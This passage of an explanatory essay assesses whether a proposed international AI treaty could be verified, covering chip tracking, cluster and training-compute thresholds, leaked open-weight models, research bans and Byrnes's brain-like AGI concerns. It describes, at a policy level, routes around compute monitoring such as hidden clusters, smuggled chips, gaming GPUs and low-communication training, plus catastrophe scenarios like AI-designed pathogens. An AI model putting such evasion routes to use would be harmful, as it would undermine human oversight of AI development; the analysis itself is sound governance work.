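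Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public data. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller facilities, but Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that a government or company could hide one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They consider only whether monitoring is technically possible, so legal disputes or a country's refusal to admit inspectors could make it fail sooner.

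Other proposed treaties set limits that are easier to enforce. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, Andrea Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), and Anthony Aguirre would ban clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000). Both proposals would also require licences for much smaller clusters, starting at about 100 and 1,000 H100-equivalents respectively. Both would ban training runs only above 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit, so they would allow a run equal to many human lifetimes of learning.

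### Tracking chips from the factory

Governments don't need to search for chips they have tracked since manufacture. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make nearly all the fast memory the processors need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a registered data centre.

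Koopmanschap and Barten expect chip tracking to keep working as the number of chips needed for dangerous AI falls, because inspectors track each chip separately. Stealing enough chips would be easier if only a few were needed, but there is no particular number below which tracking stops working. If tracking proved unreliable, governments could also stop production at the few factories that make the chips.

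Tracking new chips doesn't locate those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips. They think investigators could trace many of the others, but around a million might remain unaccounted for. Epoch AI separately estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate is 660,000, about 3% of the world's stock.

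Those chips are probably spread among many owners, but if one H100 can do what a brain does, even 1% of the middle estimate could be enough to run 6,600 human-level AIs. The untracked stock should shrink, because AI chips usually stay in use for only a few years. Tracking would work better the longer a treaty lasted, provided that few new chips escaped tracking.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) warn that training methods that need less communication between chips could make training harder to detect and shut down, though they think export controls would still be useful.

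Gaming chips are a bigger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten leave them out of their analysis. Under the treaty, Scher and colleagues would count them only when someone gathers more than 16 H100-equivalents, which takes about 96 RTX 4090s. People had apparently bought 130,000 RTX 4090s by early 2023, which together have the arithmetic speed of about 22,000 H100s.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes expects that by the time someone invents AGI, the world will have enough chips to run hundreds of millions of copies at human speed. This is consistent with his estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, at which 20.2 million H100s could run about 200 million copies if they had enough memory. Stopping chip production would then be too late to make such an AI scarce.

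Governments could try to monitor gaming PCs as well. Scher and colleagues doubt that this would work, and they think it would be wrong even if it did. They want to stop AI research before consumer computers become dangerous enough for anyone to consider monitoring them.

### Models that people have already copied

Controlling chips also can't take back a model that people have downloaded or stolen. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had released many of them openly. Scher and colleagues accept that no treaty can stop people from using these models, but they hope to prevent large improvements to them, so the treaty limits further training to 10^23 FLOP.

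Smaller changes that took less than 10^22 FLOP would need no approval. One H100 at half speed could do that much training in about eight months, and 16 could do it in two weeks. Byrnes argues in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* that adapting a finished AGI is about as risky as training one from scratch. If so, a threshold that is reasonable for ordinary language models would be far too high for a leaked AGI.

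Limits on cluster size would give governments some control over who could run a large leaked model. Kimi K3.1 Pro fills 18 H100s even at 4 bits per parameter, so anyone running it on H100s would have to register them. But a single gaming card is far below the limit, and open-weight models that fit on one have been matching earlier frontier models within about a year, so this control might not last long.

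A treaty therefore has to stop training before anyone produces a model that is dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues warn that once such a model exists, governments would have to monitor how people use AI as well as how they train it, and that this would be more invasive. They don't know how hard monitoring use would be. In August 2025 they judged that existing models didn't seem able to speed up work on superintelligence much.

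This matters for their November 2025 claim that the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today". They warned that new methods or more capable models could weaken it. AI systems have since become much better at mathematics and programming, two of the main skills in AI research. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 would probably have to restrict how people use some existing models, which the draft mostly avoids.

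### Whether governments can restrict research

Scher and colleagues don't believe limits on chips are enough by themselves, and would also ban research that makes AI more capable or reduces the computation needed to train it. If the computation needed for training fell threefold each year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need only 16 in about six years. Progress can also come in jumps, as when the Transformer alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of about seven. A completely different approach to AI might need so little hardware that limits on chips would no longer work.

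The ban could therefore cover approaches other than language models, including brain-inspired AI. MIRI and Byrnes agree that a much more efficient learning algorithm would defeat chip monitoring. They differ over whether governments could keep people from finding one.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check that nobody was breaking such a ban. Monitoring chips would miss much of the work, because researchers developed about half of the new methods used in two leading language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-equivalents. Scher knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and researchers need far more chips to learn which ones. Those larger experiments would make research on language models easier to detect, though this might not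 help against a method that works well at small scale.

Authorities would therefore have to watch people as well. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. His list of 28 measures includes rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers, permanent auditors at AI companies, and software that checks research code for banned work. Some already have close equivalents, such as the full-time inspectors that American regulators have kept at every nuclear power plant since 1978.

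Scher also expects most researchers to obey the law and investors to withdraw their money. He guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1% and 10% of its previous level. If progress slowed in proportion, even at 10% the computation needed would fall by only about a tenth each year, and the drop from 10,000 chips to 16 would take almost 60 years instead of six. This calculation is optimistic and rests on a speculative number. It also assumes steady progress, but a single discovery by a small group could reduce the computation needed much sooner.

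Scher expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of this research, perhaps all of it, by the time a treaty takes effect. They are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers, especially if they run on consumer hardware. But governments could monitor AI systems much more closely than they could ethically monitor people.

Byrnes is more pessimistic about restricting research. He thinks progress towards AGI depends mainly on researchers who play with toy models and publish their results online, and that regulating this would be "a hell of an ask". He thinks such regulation is so unlikely that discussing it is a waste of time. He also worries that campaigns against language models help researchers who want to replace them with something more powerful, because those researchers can say that they dislike language models too and present their own work as safer.

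If progress depends on many people publishing ideas and sharing code, as Byrnes's description of the research suggests, a law against publishing would slow it even if inspectors never found a hidden computer. Each group would have to discover more for itself. The ban would do less if one small team already had most of the necessary ideas. This is possible if, as he believes, very little work separates the first impressive results from superintelligence.

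Such a law might also be hard to pass in time. People can see what language models do, so governments have some reason to act. Byrnes expects a brain-like system to look unimpressive until shortly before it becomes dangerous. If he is right, governments would have to ban the research while it still seemed to be going nowhere.

### Whether larger clusters would keep people safe

Byrnes thinks that monitoring giant data centres would help only marginally, even though they should run better AI than small clusters. Ten thousand H100s do about 600 times as much arithmetic as 16, so their owners could run hundreds of times as many copies of the same AI, or a stronger one. The owners could use this AI to find security flaws before attackers do, design vaccines or look for secret projects.

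But as Byrnes points out, a small group's AI needs only enough ability to cause a catastrophe. MIRI doesn't rely on defence either. Scher and colleagues expect at least some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, to be cheap to use and very hard to defend against. Even if defenders could eventually protect everyone, attackers might act first. For example, repairing every important computer system takes time, and an attacker needs only one that is still vulnerable.

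How much this matters depends on what the small group can do with its AI. Sixteen H100s could run 16 human-level AIs if each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, or 160 on Byrnes's estimate. A few AIs with the skills of brilliant virologists might be enough to design a pathogen, but they would still need someone to make it, and suppliers or laboratory staff might notice. An AI that attacks computers would face fewer such obstacles. Large defenders therefore have a better chance against some threats than others, even if nobody can find the attacker's chips.

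A treaty like MIRI's would also reduce the large clusters' advantage, because their owners could run existing models but couldn't train much stronger ones. A group that secretly developed a brain-like AI could then have the most capable system in the world on a few chips, while the cluster owners had thousands of copies of a weaker one. Without a treaty, the large clusters would probably stay ahead, but their owners would be free to build the superintelligence that MIRI wants to prevent.
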